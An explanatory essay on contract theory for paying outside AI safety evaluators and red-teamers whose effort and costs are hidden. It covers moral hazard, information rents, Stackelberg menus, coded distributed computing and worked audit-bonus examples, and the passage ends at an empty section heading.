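# Stackelberg contracts for paying outside AI auditors whose effort and costs are hidden

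## Why paying an outside AI evaluator is a contract problem

Outside evaluators of AI test a model or inspect its maker's safety practices without working for the maker. Some do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to draw out harmful or forbidden behaviour. Some work more like financial auditors, reading internal documents, questioning staff and judging whether the company's safety claims are justified.

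The transaction has up to three parties. The developer is the company whose model or practices are tested. The evaluator is the outside person or organisation that tests them. The payer sets the reward, and may be the developer or someone else, such as a foundation or a government. Economists call the payer the principal and the evaluator the agent, though in AI "agent" usually means software that acts on its own.

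The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger from models that automate research and development, and later issued an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In early December 2026, these four companies, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

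According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a mix of philanthropy and payments by developers generally funds outside AI evaluations. Developer and evaluator usually negotiate each contract from scratch and keep its terms confidential. The payer cannot see how hard the evaluator works and does not know what the work costs, so it cannot buy an evaluation as it would an ordinary good, by inspecting it on delivery and shopping around for the lowest price.

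### Hidden effort and private cost

The first difficulty is hidden effort. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) opens with the example of a brand that hires a social media influencer and may be unable or unwilling to observe how much effort goes into the post. The brand sees the views and sales, but weak results may come from low effort or bad luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The payer benefits from the result, the other side bears the cost of producing it, and pay can depend only on what the payer sees.

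If a red-teamer has access to a model for two weeks and reports no serious flaw, the payer can't tell whether the search was thorough and the model is safe, or the search was careless and the model is dangerous. A report full of flaws is also ambiguous, because the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Nor does a report with few findings show that the evaluator was idle, because other obstacles can hold up the work. Brundage and colleagues list tight limits on the number of queries, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who swap in a weaker model without notice when their systems are overloaded.

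Private costs create a separate problem, called adverse selection. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (Dahleh, Horel and Niazi, 2024) discusses a planner who pays motorists to drive in a way that cuts emissions. Gentle driving takes longer, and only the driver knows how much the lost time matters, so a patient driver can pose as a hurried one and hold out for a larger reward. In AI evaluation, suppose two firms quote for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. One already employs biologists and has tests left over from its last job, while the other must bring in subcontractors. The first firm's costs may be half the second's, but the payer sees only the quotes.

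A payer could watch every hour of testing and still not know what an hour costs, or know the evaluator's payroll to the last dollar and still not know whether the staff spent the time on the model. Alon and colleagues sort the theory accordingly:

| | Payer sees the action | Action hidden from payer |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer knows the cost type** | Trivial | Classic contract theory: Grossman and Hart, 1983 |
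| **Cost type hidden (a single number)** | Mechanism design: Myerson, 1981 | The model of Alon and colleagues |

In the trivial cell the payer names the work, checks it and pays what it cost.

When the payer can see evaluators' work but not their costs, it runs something like a procurement auction, asking evaluators for their costs and assigning work based on their answers. Under Myerson's theory, adapted from selling to buying, some set of payments makes honest answers worthwhile if and only if an evaluator with a lower cost never receives less work than one with a higher cost.

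When the evaluator's costs are known but its work is hidden, the payer has to tie payment to results. A flat fee gives the evaluator no reason to work, because it collects the fee either way and keeps more of it by doing less. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) restates a theorem of Hermalin and Katz that payment by results can induce an action only if no mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of results at a lower cost. If a quick scan would yield the same reports, with the same odds, as a careful search, no payment based on the reports alone will get the evaluator to do the careful search.

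The usual advice on auditor independence is that payment should not depend on an audit's results. Brundage and colleagues hold this view because an auditor with a financial stake in the verdict is no longer independent. But in the standard model, auditors put in effort because their pay depends on the results. A payer who wants both independence and effort needs to base pay on something else, such as evidence of the work itself.

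The last cell combines the two difficulties and is harder than either alone. Giving more work to cheaper evaluators is still necessary for honesty, but Alon and colleagues prove that it is no longer sufficient, because an evaluator can now lie about its cost and shirk at the same time.

Finding the best set of contracts can become computationally intractable when evaluators differ in more than one number. This happens in a model by Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, where the hidden trait is skill, meaning how well a person turns effort into results. Even a close approximation is intractable in their model, including when the person has only a handful of possible actions. Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a given amount of effort has the same chances of success whoever supplies it. That is a strong assumption for red-teaming, where results depend heavily on the tester's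 skill.

### Who moves first

In a two-stage Stackelberg contract, the payer first commits to a set of rewards, and evaluators then choose whether to take part and how hard to work. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Distributed Coded Machine Learning*, solved a version with verifiable effort for a platform that buys computation from many machines. Commitment matters in any version because if the payer could rewrite the terms after reading the report, the evaluator would have no reason to respond to the original terms.

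Although the payer moves first, economists solve the game from the end. *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* (2019) has a simple case, in which the owner of a machine-learning model buys computing power from many separate workers. A worker who receives a price *q* per unit and supplies *P* units earns

*qP* − *κcP*²,

where *c* is the worker's own cost parameter and *κ* a constant. The square means that each extra unit costs more than the one before. The worker adds power until the next unit costs as much as it pays, that is, until *q* = 2*κcP*. The worker's reply to any price is therefore *P* = *q*/(2*κc*), up to the limit of the machine.

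The owner can choose a price sensibly only after working out how much computing power each price will bring. Substituting that amount for *P* in the bill, *qP*, gives *q*²/(2*κc*). Doubling the price doubles the computing power, so it quadruples the bill. The owner weighs that bill against the value of finishing sooner. An owner who treated the supply of power as fixed would conclude that the best price was close to zero, and would get almost no work.

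Dahleh and colleagues describe the same procedure as reverse-engineering. The payer picks the effort it wants and works back to the incentive that would produce it. If it does not know the other side's type, the best it can do with a single price is to average over the types it thinks possible. (The "two-stage contract" in their title is something else: two rounds of play, with the first round's behaviour setting the second round's incentive.)

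### The terms of a contract

Let *c* be the evaluator's cost per unit of effort, *e* the units of effort it puts in, and *T* its expected payment. Five terms cover most of what a contract has to do.

The *participation constraint* is the condition that expected pay at least covers the cost of the work:

*T* − *ce* ≥ 0.

A *menu* is a set of contracts from which evaluators with different costs choose. If *C* is the set of possible costs and *k*(*c*) the contract meant for cost *c*, the menu is

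{*k*(*c*) : *c* in *C*}.

*Incentive compatibility* means that an evaluator does best by choosing the contract and the effort meant for it. Write *T*(*k*, *e*) for the expected pay under contract *k* after effort *e*, and put a star on the intended choices. Then, for every contract *k* on the menu and every level of effort *e*,

*T*(*k*\*, *e*\*) − *ce*\* ≥ *T*(*k*, *e*) − *ce*.

When the payer can verify effort, each contract sets its own effort level *e*, and the evaluator can cheat only by picking a contract meant for someone else.

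*Limited liability* rules out negative payments. For every possible result *j*, the payment satisfies

*t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 0.

An evaluator that misses a flaw can lose a bonus, but the payer cannot fine it.

An *information rent* is the pay above cost that a low-cost evaluator keeps because the payer cannot tell it from a high-cost one. The low-cost evaluator can always take the other's contract and do the same work more cheaply. With subscripts *L* and *H* for low and high cost, its rent is therefore at least the difference in unit cost times the high-cost evaluator's workload:

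*T*<sub>*L*</sub> − *c*<sub>*L*</sub>*e*<sub>*L*</sub> ≥ (*c*<sub>*H*</sub> − *c*<sub>*L*</sub>)*e*<sub>*H*</sub>.

A numerical example from Alon and colleagues illustrates these terms. An evaluator's unit cost is 1 or 4, with equal probability. One unit of effort always yields a result worth 10 to the payer, ten units always yield one worth 30, and three units yield either result with equal probability. The payer offers a menu of two contracts. The first pays 14 only for the result worth 30, and the second pays 4 only for the result worth 10. The low-cost evaluator takes the first contract, puts in ten units and keeps 14 − 10 = 4. The high-cost evaluator takes the second, puts in one unit and keeps 4 − 4 = 0, which is just enough for it to take part.

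The low-cost evaluator could take the second contract and keep 4 − 1 = 3, so private costs alone mean the payer must leave it a profit of 3. If the payer could watch the work, it could offer 13 for the ten units. Hidden effort raises the price to 14. At 13, the evaluator would keep 3 by doing the full job, but it could expect 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 by putting in three units for an even chance of a good result. At 14, the two choices are worth the same to the evaluator, and by the usual convention it makes the one the payer prefers. The payer nets 11 on average. If it had known the costs and seen the effort, it could have bought the same work at cost and netted 13.

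### Security games

Another kind of Stackelberg game, the security game, has entered the discussion of AI oversight. A defender with limited resources commits to a pattern of inspections or patrols, and an attacker observes the pattern and picks one target. If the defender has covered that target, it loses less and the attacker gains less, so the defender randomises to leave no obvious gap. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to plan patrols.

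*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same method for deciding where to send scarce AI evaluators. The targets would be coding, medicine and law, which differ in how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The adversary would represent either a real attacker who exploits lightly checked areas or uncertainty about where the failures lie.

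A security game and a pay contract have the same order of moves but little else in common. In a security game, the first mover allocates coverage to deter an opponent, whereas in a contract it offers money to recruit a supplier. In Kim and colleagues' proposal, reviewers differ in strengths and costs, but they are treated as the defender's resources and test whatever domain they are assigned. A contract model covers whether they would accept the fee and, if they did, whether they would do the job properly. An organisation could need both models, the security game to decide that medicine deserves more testing than coding and the contract to get the medical testing done.

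### Five assumptions

The two-stage contract works well for buying computation. Applying it to AI evaluation requires five assumptions, each of which is easier to defend for a computing platform than for an audit.

1. *Effort is verifiable.* The platform in Ding and colleagues' model sees when each worker returns a result. Someone who pays for an evaluation receives a report, often with little in it to show how much searching lies behind the findings.

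2. *The work is divisible and interchangeable.* Ding and colleagues' platform cuts one large calculation into coded pieces and can rebuild the answer from the first *k* results out of *n*, whichever workers they come from. This is divisible compute: separate pieces whose results add up. Ten red-teamers may all find the same flaw, or miss one that an eleventh would have spotted in an hour.

3. *The payer wants the truth.* A platform gains nothing from a wrong answer to its own calculation. A developer that pays for its own audit may well prefer a clean report to an accurate one, and Brundage and colleagues warn of the "rubber stamping" they see in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

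4. *The payer knows the spread of costs.* It need not know any one evaluator's cost, but Ding and colleagues' platform knows how many workers there are of each type, and Alon and colleagues take the distribution of costs to be public. Errors here are expensive: Dütting and colleagues note that optimal contracts depend on perfect knowledge of their inputs and are sensitive to small changes in them. Dedicated AI safety evaluation probably employs only a few hundred people full time, mostly under confidential contracts, so a payer has few prices to learn from.

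5. *The payer can measure the value of a result when payment falls due.* In the standard model the payer sees what the result is worth and then pays. The worth of a null result depends on harm that may appear months after the model's release, or never, and the evaluator will want its money before then.

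## A computing platform that pays workers with private costs

When a payer can check how much work a worker has done, only the worker's cost stays hidden, and the payer can find the best contract with a little algebra. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, use "verifiable" to mean that a court could observe both the quantity delivered and the payment, and could penalise whichever side broke the contract. A platform that rents computing power from strangers' machines comes close to meeting this standard, because the result of a calculation has either arrived or not.

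### One worker with two possible costs

Suppose that each unit of effort *e* is worth 12 to the payer and that the effort costs the worker

*ce*²/2,

where *c* is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The payer knows the odds but not the worker's actual *c*.

A payer who knew *c* would buy effort until the next unit cost as much as it was worth, which happens when *ce* = 12. It would buy 12 units from a low-cost worker and 6 from a high-cost one. If it paid exactly what the work cost, it would pay the low-cost worker 72 for work worth 144, or the high-cost worker 36 for work worth 72. Its gain would be 72 or 36, which averages 54.

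These two offers fail once *c* is private. A low-cost worker earns nothing from the offer meant for it, but it can take the other offer, do 6 units at a cost of 18, collect 36 and keep 18. Both types would therefore choose the smaller job, and the payer's average gain would drop to 36.

To get the larger job done, the payer has to add an information rent. If the high-cost job has size *e*<sub>*H*</sub>, the payer offers *e*<sub>*H*</sub>² for it, which just covers the high-cost worker's expense. A low-cost worker could do the same job for half that amount, so its rent is

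*e*<sub>*H*</sub>² − *e*<sub>*H*</sub>²/2 = *e*<sub>*H*</sub>²/2.

With the jobs still at 12 and 6 units, the rent is 18 and the payer's average gain is 45. The payer can do better by shrinking the high-cost job. Its average gain is

½(12*e*<sub>*L*</sub> − *e*<sub>*L*</sub>²/2 − *e*<sub>*H*</sub>²/2) + ½(12*e*<sub>*H*</sub> − *e*<sub>*H*</sub>²).

The low-cost worker's effort, *e*<sub>*L*</sub>, affects only its own value and cost, so 12 is still the best choice. The high-cost worker's effort appears in both brackets because it also determines the rent. Its terms add up to ½(12*e*<sub>*H*</sub> − 3*e*<sub>*H*</sub>²/2), which is largest at *e*<sub>*H*</sub> = 4. The best menu therefore pays 16 for 4 units and 80 for 12 units, where the 80 covers the low-cost worker's cost of 72 plus a rent of 8. A high-cost worker has no reason to take the larger job, which would cost it 144.

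The payer could use a simpler scheme, posting one price *p* per unit and letting the worker decide how much to supply. The worker would supply *p*/*c* units, which averages 3*p*/4, so the payer would gain (12 − *p*) × 3*p*/4 on average. This gain is largest at a price of 6, where the low-cost worker supplies 6 units and the high-cost worker supplies 3.

| Offer | Effort at low cost | Effort at high cost | Worker's average profit | Payer's average gain |
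|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 12 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| Menu with the same efforts | 12 | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| Best menu | 12 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Best single price | 6 | 3 | 13.5 | 27 |

In this example, the payer loses 6 because it does not know the worker's cost, and another 21 if it uses a single price instead of a menu. At a single price, the worker profits on every unit that costs it less than 6, and even the low-cost worker stops at half the efficient amount. With a menu, the payer sets a price for each whole job, so it can ask for 12 units without paying the twelfth unit's cost for every unit.

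The high-cost worker does less than it would if the payer knew its costs. At 6 units, its last unit costs about what it is worth, so the payer loses little by dropping it, and a smaller job is less tempting to a low-cost worker. Going from 6 units to 4 loses the payer 4 if the worker has high costs and saves it 10 in rent if the worker has low costs. Cutting below 4 units loses more than it saves. Laffont and Martimort call this the trade-off between rent extraction and efficiency. The cut grows as low-cost workers become more likely. If nine workers in ten have low costs, the best job for a high-cost worker is only about 1.1 units.

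The payer has to stick to the menu for this to work. Once a worker has picked the 4-unit job, the payer knows that the worker's costs are high, and both sides could gain by enlarging the job to 6 units. But if low-cost workers expected the job to be enlarged, they would pick it too.

With more than two types, each type's pay depends on the pay of the type with the next-higher cost. *Stochastic Coded Federated Learning* (2022) applies this rule to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. A server pays the devices for the privacy they give up. The highest-cost type receives exactly its cost, and every other type receives the pay of the type with the next-higher cost plus its own cost of supplying the extra amount. The two-type menu follows the same rule. Going from 4 units to 12 costs the low-cost worker 64, so that worker receives the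 high-cost worker's pay of 16 plus 64, or 80. *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025) measures effort as the number of passes a participant makes over its data times the number of samples.

### Coded redundancy

The platform in Ding and colleagues' model has to multiply a large matrix **A** by a list of numbers **x**, a routine step in training machine-learning models. Each row of the matrix yields one number of the answer, so different machines can work on different rows. Some machines, called *stragglers*, finish much later than the rest, and a platform that needs every piece has to wait for the slowest one.

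To avoid the wait, the platform can assign redundant work. It splits **A** into a top half **A**₁ and a bottom half **A**₂. Worker 1 computes **A**₁**x**, worker 2 computes **A**₂**x** and worker 3 computes (**A**₁ + **A**₂)**x**. Any two results are enough to recover **Ax**. If worker 1 is late, the platform subtracts worker 2's result from worker 3's to get **A**₁**x**. For example, if the first number in worker 3's result is 12 and the first in worker 2's is 5, the first in worker 1's would have been 7.

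Lee, Lam and colleagues analysed the general version in *Speeding Up Distributed Machine Learning Using Codes* (2015). The platform cuts the matrix into *k* equal pieces and mixes them into *n* coded pieces, one per worker, so that it can recover the answer from any *k* results. Codes with this property are called maximum distance separable (MDS) codes.

Their formulas show why this is better than giving the same piece to two machines. Suppose the whole job would take one machine an hour plus a random delay averaging another hour, and both times shrink in proportion to the size of the piece. Ten workers with ten separate pieces take 24 minutes on average, because the platform waits for the last of them. If the platform cuts the job into five pieces and gives each to two workers, the average rises to 26 minutes, because each piece is twice as big. With a code that needs any seven of the ten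 results, the average falls to 18 minutes.

Too much redundancy is also slow. If one result were enough, every worker would have to do the entire job, and even the fastest would take 66 minutes on average. Because of its redundancy, the seven-of-ten code also needs 43% more storage than ten separate pieces do. Lee and colleagues prove that, for large teams, the best code is faster than uncoded work by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of workers.

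### The platform's offer

Lee and colleagues assumed the workers would cooperate, while Ding and colleagues asked what the platform would have to pay them. They sorted workers into types by their cost *c* per unit of time, average speed *μ* and start-up time *a*. A worker with *ℓ* rows needs *aℓ* units of time plus a random delay that averages *ℓ*/*μ*. Neither the worker nor the platform knows in advance how long a given round will take.

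The platform moves first. It announces which types it wants, how many rows each will process and what it will pay for each finishing place. Workers then decide whether to join and which type to claim to be. When enough results have arrived, the platform tells the remaining workers to stop, and it pays the workers that finished in time. A straggler gets nothing for the round, so a worker judges the offer by its average reward. If a type-*m* worker claims to be type *j*, its expected payoff is

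*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *c*<sub>*m*</sub>E[*T*],

where *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the average reward for type *j* and E[*T*] is the expected length of the round. Every worker bears the cost of the full round, because one that finishes early has to wait for the next round and cannot take other work in the meantime. The platform tries to minimise

*γ*₁E[*T*] + *γ*₂ ∑ *N*<sub>*m*</sub>*p*<sub>*m*</sub>,

where *N*<sub>*m*</sub> is the number of workers of type *m*, the sum covers the types it hires, and the two weights express how much it cares about time and money.

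If workers could claim to be any type, they would all claim the best-paid one, because the claim would change their reward but not their cost. Ding and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the platform knows each worker's speed and start-up time, so a worker can lie only about its cost.

Workers also choose only whether to take part. The platform sets the number of rows, and a worker that joins computes them at whatever speed its machine runs that day. In the two-type example, the payer separated low-cost workers from high-cost ones by offering jobs of different sizes. This platform can only decide which types to leave out, because each worker's load depends on its speed and all workers are occupied for the same time.

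### The cost-performance ratio

With ten types, a platform that compared every possible team would have 1,023 combinations to check. Ding and colleagues reduce the problem to a ranking. They first combine speed and start-up time into one measure of performance,

*φ* = *μ*/(1 + *μλ*),

where *λ* is the positive solution of e<sup>*μ*(*λ* − *a*)</sup> = 1 + *μλ*. If the platform shares out the rows in the best way and the team is large, a job of *r* rows takes

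E[*T*] = *r*/∑ *N*<sub>*m*</sub>*φ*<sub>*m*</sub>.

A worker's performance is therefore the number of rows it adds to the team's output per unit of time, and the team's total is the sum of these contributions. The *cost-performance ratio* is *c*/*φ*, the cost of a worker's time divided by its performance. In the paper's simulations, one type that costs 16 per unit of time ranks ahead of a type that costs 5, because it processes about four times as many rows in the same time.

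Theorem 1 covers a platform that knows everyone's costs. It goes down the list from the lowest ratio and keeps adding types as long as

*c*<sub>*n*</sub>/*φ*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂ ∑ *N*<sub>*m*</sub>*c*<sub>*m*</sub>) / (*γ*₂ ∑ *N*<sub>*m*</sub>*φ*<sub>*m*</sub>),

where the sums run over types 1 to *n*. The right-hand side is the team's total cost, including the cost of time, per unit of performance. A type that costs more than this would raise the average. Each worker receives *c*<sub>*m*</sub>E[*T*], exactly what the round costs it.

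Theorem 2 covers private costs. The platform still hires from the top of the same list, but it now stops at the type *n* that minimises

*γ*₁/∑ *N*<sub>*m*</sub>*φ*<sub>*m*</sub> + *γ*₂*c*<sub>*n*</sub>/*φ*<sub>*n*</sub>.

The reward for type *m* is

*p*<sub>*m*</sub> = *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> × (*c*<sub>*n*</sub>/*φ*<sub>*n*</sub>) × E[*T*].

All workers earn the same rate per unit of performance, and the rate is just high enough to attract the last type hired. Workers with lower ratios of cost to performance keep the difference as rent. A worker gains nothing by lying about its cost, because its reward depends on its own performance and on a rate it cannot change. Adding another type shortens the job but raises the rate for everyone already on the team.

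This kind of shortcut also appears outside computing. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) deals with workers who choose whether to make an effort, who are paid only if they succeed, and whose cost and probability of success are both private. Their incentive to report honestly depends only on the ratio of cost to probability of success, although the payer cares about each number separately.

In the simulations of Ding and colleagues' general model, the platform could work out the costs that are meant to be private. Each of the ten types has its own speed and start-up time, and Ding and colleagues assume the platform knows both for every worker, so it could look up a worker's speed in the list of types and read off the cost. Costs are private only if workers with the same speed can have different costs, as in the special case that Ding and colleagues treat next.

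### A worked hiring decision

If all workers have the same speed and start-up time, the platform only has to rank them by cost. It chooses how far down the list to go by minimising

(weight on time / workers hired) + (weight on pay × highest cost hired).

The number of workers does not appear in the second term because twice as many workers finish the job in half the time. The platform pays for the same total time, and only the rate changes.

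Take a weight of 100 on time and 1 on pay, and three groups of five workers with costs of 2, 5 and 15.

| Groups hired | Workers | Time term | Pay term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 2 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Costs 2 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | **15** |
| All three | 15 | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |

The platform hires the two cheapest groups and pays all ten workers at rate 5. The five workers with a cost of 2 keep 3 per unit of time as rent. Hiring the third group would save some time, but the platform would have to triple everyone's rate. If the weight on time were 1,000, the platform would hire all three groups.

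If the platform knew the workers' costs, it would hire the same ten workers and pay half of them 2 and half 5, an average of 3.5. The total would be 13.5 instead of 15, so private costs raise it by about 11%. In this example, private costs do not worsen the order of hiring, and the cheaper workers gain all that the platform loses.

The best code is also simple in this case. The platform should wait for results from a fixed share of the workers, and that share depends only on speed and start-up time. With the delays in the earlier 18-minute example, the share is about 68%, or seven results out of ten.

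### How the loss changes with the number of workers

Ding and colleagues simulated a job of 1,000 rows with ten types of worker in equal numbers, a weight of 2,000 on time and a weight of 1 on pay. As the total number of workers grew, the platform hired fewer types because more workers of the best types were available. Workers' profits generally fell. Above about 3,400 workers, the platform did as well as it would have if it had known workers' costs. It had enough workers to hire only the type with the lowest ratio, whether or not it knew the costs, and no hired worker had a lower cost to hide.

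The same thing happens in the worked example when each group has 34 or more workers. The platform then hires only the cheapest group in either case and pays a rate of 2.

The loss does not fall steadily on the way there. Ding and colleagues report that with around 1,400 workers, the platform hired four types when costs were private and three when it knew the costs. They explain that it accepted a somewhat larger bill to avoid a long wait. The example deserves some caution because their published settings and formulas give three types in both cases for that many workers, although the same settings do reproduce the threshold of about 3,400.

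In a further test, the platform did not know how many workers of each type there were, only that each worker had a 10% chance of belonging to each type. The extra loss from this uncertainty disappeared above about 400 workers, when the actual number of each type came close to the expected number.

The loss vanishes completely partly because workers are sorted into types, since this result requires hundreds of workers with exactly the same cost. If everyone's cost were slightly different, the last worker hired would always cost a little more than the others, and the rents would shrink without reaching zero. More generally, competition can replace information about costs when there are thousands of similar suppliers, which AI safety evaluation does not have.

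### Workers who choose their own speed

The workers in *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* do decide how much computing power to supply. The owner of the model knows their costs and has a fixed budget *B*. If there are *K* identical workers and the owner cares enough about time to spend the whole budget, the best price per unit of power is

*q* = √(2*Bκc*/*K*).

If four times as many workers share the same budget, the price per unit of power halves and each worker supplies half as much power, so total power doubles. But this system doesn't use coding that would let it finish a training step without the slowest workers, so each step ends only when every worker has finished.

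The paper's simulations used a standard set of handwritten digit images and averaged 50 runs. Adding workers at first shortened the time needed to reach a target error rate, because more varied data reduced the number of training steps needed. Beyond a certain number, waiting for the slowest worker outweighed this benefit, and training took longer. The best number of workers rose with the budget. Ding and colleagues' platform avoids much of this wait because its code lets it ignore the slowest workers.

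*Reliable Distributed Computing for Metaverse* (Jiang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) combines coded computing with a model in which workers choose how fast to work. Vehicles with spare computing power help render virtual-reality images for other vehicles. Every participant receives a base payment, and those among the first *K* to finish can earn a bonus. In the model, a worker's optimal speed grows with the logarithm of the bonus, so each doubling of the bonus adds the same amount of speed.

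Jiang and colleagues also consider workers that take a job and do it badly. Customers rate each worker's past performance, and the system screens out workers whose scores are too low. In one simulation, a worker built up a good score, then kept serving a few customers well and cheated the others 90% of the time. Its score dropped sharply when the system pooled everyone's ratings, but kept rising when the favoured customers relied only on their own experience.

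### Paying without knowing the range of costs

Ding and colleagues' platform needs to know which costs workers might have and roughly how common each is. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. Its payer has a fixed budget and sees who contributes, but knows nothing about anyone's costs and does not ask for bids. A typical case is a video platform that wants to attract creators. The contributions have diminishing returns, meaning each new one adds less when there are already many.

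They propose paying each contributor a share of the budget equal to the share of the total value that would disappear without it:

payment = budget × (value with everyone − value without this contributor) / value with everyone.

Suppose the budget is 100 and two contributors are worth 6 each alone but only 10 together, because their work overlaps. If both take part, removing either one would reduce the total value by 4, so each receives 100 × 4/10 = 40. If their costs are 30 and 45, the second stays out. The first is then responsible for the whole value and receives all 100. A payer who knew the costs could have hired both for 75 and obtained a value of 10 instead of 6.

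Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the loss has a limit. Let *λ* be the highest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. In any stable outcome, where no contributor would gain by changing its decision, the payer gets at least

(1 − *λ*)/(2 − *λ*)

of the most that it could get on the same budget if it knew every cost. When each cost is tiny compared with the budget, this is about half. No fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half, even if it treats contributors differently or the contributions do not overlap.

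The Shapley value, a well-known alternative, credits each contributor with its average added value over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. It seems fairer and always pays out the full budget, but Anagnostides and colleagues construct a case with four contributors in which no outcome is stable under Shapley payments, because someone always wants to join or leave. Under their own rule, a stable outcome exists whenever every cost is below the budget, although contributors who adjust one at a time may need a very large number of steps to reach it.

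The guarantee weakens when contributors choose what to do as well as whether to take part. If they have *m* possible actions in total, even the best rule, which must be randomized, can fall short of the ideal by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *m*. Any rule without randomness can fall short by a factor proportional to *m*. This happens because a reward large enough for expensive work is wasteful if the work turns out to be cheap, while a small reward gets little done if the work turns out to be expensive.

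### Why the contract suits this work

Completion is easy to check. The platform counts the results as they arrive and pays for them, so it doesn't have to judge each machine's effort.

Ding and colleagues assume that workers compute honestly, but a worker may return a wrong result. If all three workers in the small example reply, the platform can check for errors by testing whether the first two results add up to the third. It loses this check if it stops after two replies to save time. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies workers who are paid for every result the platform accepts and may gain from a false one. Standard codes correct errors only if honest workers outnumber dishonest ones by some margin. In this setting, the platform can still have some chance of recovering the right answer when most workers are dishonest, because they earn nothing from results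 it rejects. Adding more dishonest workers does not change the outcome. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) describes the interaction as another Stackelberg game, for settings where a platform hires anonymous workers and cannot be sure that most are honest.

The rows of a matrix are also interchangeable. Each takes about the same amount of computing and supplies one number that no other row supplies, so a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances and the platform can pay everyone at one rate.

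Finally, the platform can code its matrix computations so that one spare worker can stand in for any member of the team. The three-worker code works because multiplying **x** by **A**₁ + **A**₂ gives the same answer as multiplying by each half and adding the results. *Straggler-resistant distributed matrix computation via coding theory* (2020), a survey of such methods, notes that codes bring large benefits only for specific classes of problems. Red-teaming is not one of them, because a payer cannot give a spare red-teamer the sum of two colleagues' assignments and later recover a missing report by subtraction.

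## A model audit in which the work cannot be seen

The computing platform could count the results it received, but a model audit's report may contain no findings to count. An example with invented round numbers shows how this affects the price.

A model has a serious flaw with probability 5%. The evaluator can work diligently, which costs it $100,000 and finds an existing flaw 80% of the time, or it can idle, which costs nothing and finds nothing. The payer can confirm that a reported flaw is real but cannot see whether the evaluator did the work. The evaluator cares only about its average profit, and limited liability rules out fines.

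### Paying only for findings

A diligent evaluator reports a flaw in 5% × 80% = 4% of audits. A bonus *B* for a finding makes the work worthwhile if

0.04*B* ≥ 100,000,

so the payer has to offer $2.5 million. Its expected bill is $100,000, exactly what the work costs, so on average hidden effort costs it nothing extra.

But the evaluator goes unpaid in 96% of audits, however well it works. It has about an even chance of completing 17 audits in a row without being paid, at a total cost of $1.7 million. A small organisation could not survive this, and even a large one would probably want extra pay for the risk.

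The payer might soften the terms by adding a fee that the evaluator receives whatever it reports. An idle evaluator would collect the fee too, so a finding must still pay $2.5 million more than a null result. A $100,000 fee would double the expected bill to $200,000.

Dütting and colleagues give a general rule for a choice between two actions. The cheapest contract pays only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under the action the payer wants divided by its probability under the other action. A null result has a ratio of 96% to 100%, or 0.96. A finding has a ratio of 4% to zero, which is infinite, so the contract should pay only for findings.

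### A free scan

Now suppose that an automated scan finds 20% of existing flaws at no cost. A diligent search still finds 80%, including everything the scan would find. The evaluator can run the scan, do nothing else and earn the bonus in 1% of audits, so diligence is worthwhile only if

0.04*B* − 100,000 ≥ 0.01*B*.

The bonus rises to about $3.33 million and the expected pay to about $133,000. The extra $33,000 is a rent, even though the payer knows exactly what the work costs. The evaluator could expect that amount, 1% of $3.33 million, from the scan alone, so diligent work must earn it at least as much profit.

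The rent grows quickly as the scan improves:

| Existing flaws the scan finds | Bonus | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $3.33 million | $133,000 | $33,000 |
| 40% | $5 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 60% | $10 million | $400,000 | $300,000 |

Better automated tools can therefore make careful work more expensive. The payer can avoid this by running the scan itself and paying only for flaws that the scan missed. A diligent evaluator finds such a flaw in 3% of audits, and an evaluator that relies on the scan never does. The bonus is still $3.33 million, but the expected pay falls back to $100,000.

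The problem is worse if the payer does not know about the scan. The payer offers $2.5 million, and under that offer diligence earns the evaluator nothing on average while the scan earns it $25,000. The evaluator therefore runs the scan, and the payer wrongly believes the null result came from a careful search.

Dütting and colleagues describe the economist Gabriel Carroll's theorem that, when a payer knows only some of the options open to the other side, the contract with the best guaranteed outcome pays a fixed share of what the result is worth. In the constructed audit, if a confirmed flaw is worth $10 million to the payer, the best share is half. At a bonus of $5 million, a diligent evaluator keeps $100,000 on average, so it will take a shortcut only if it can earn at least as much that way, which requires finding a flaw in at least 2% of audits. The payer keeps $5 million from each finding,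 so it gains at least $100,000 on average whatever shortcuts exist. A bonus of $2.5 million does not give the payer this guarantee.

### Two evaluators with different costs

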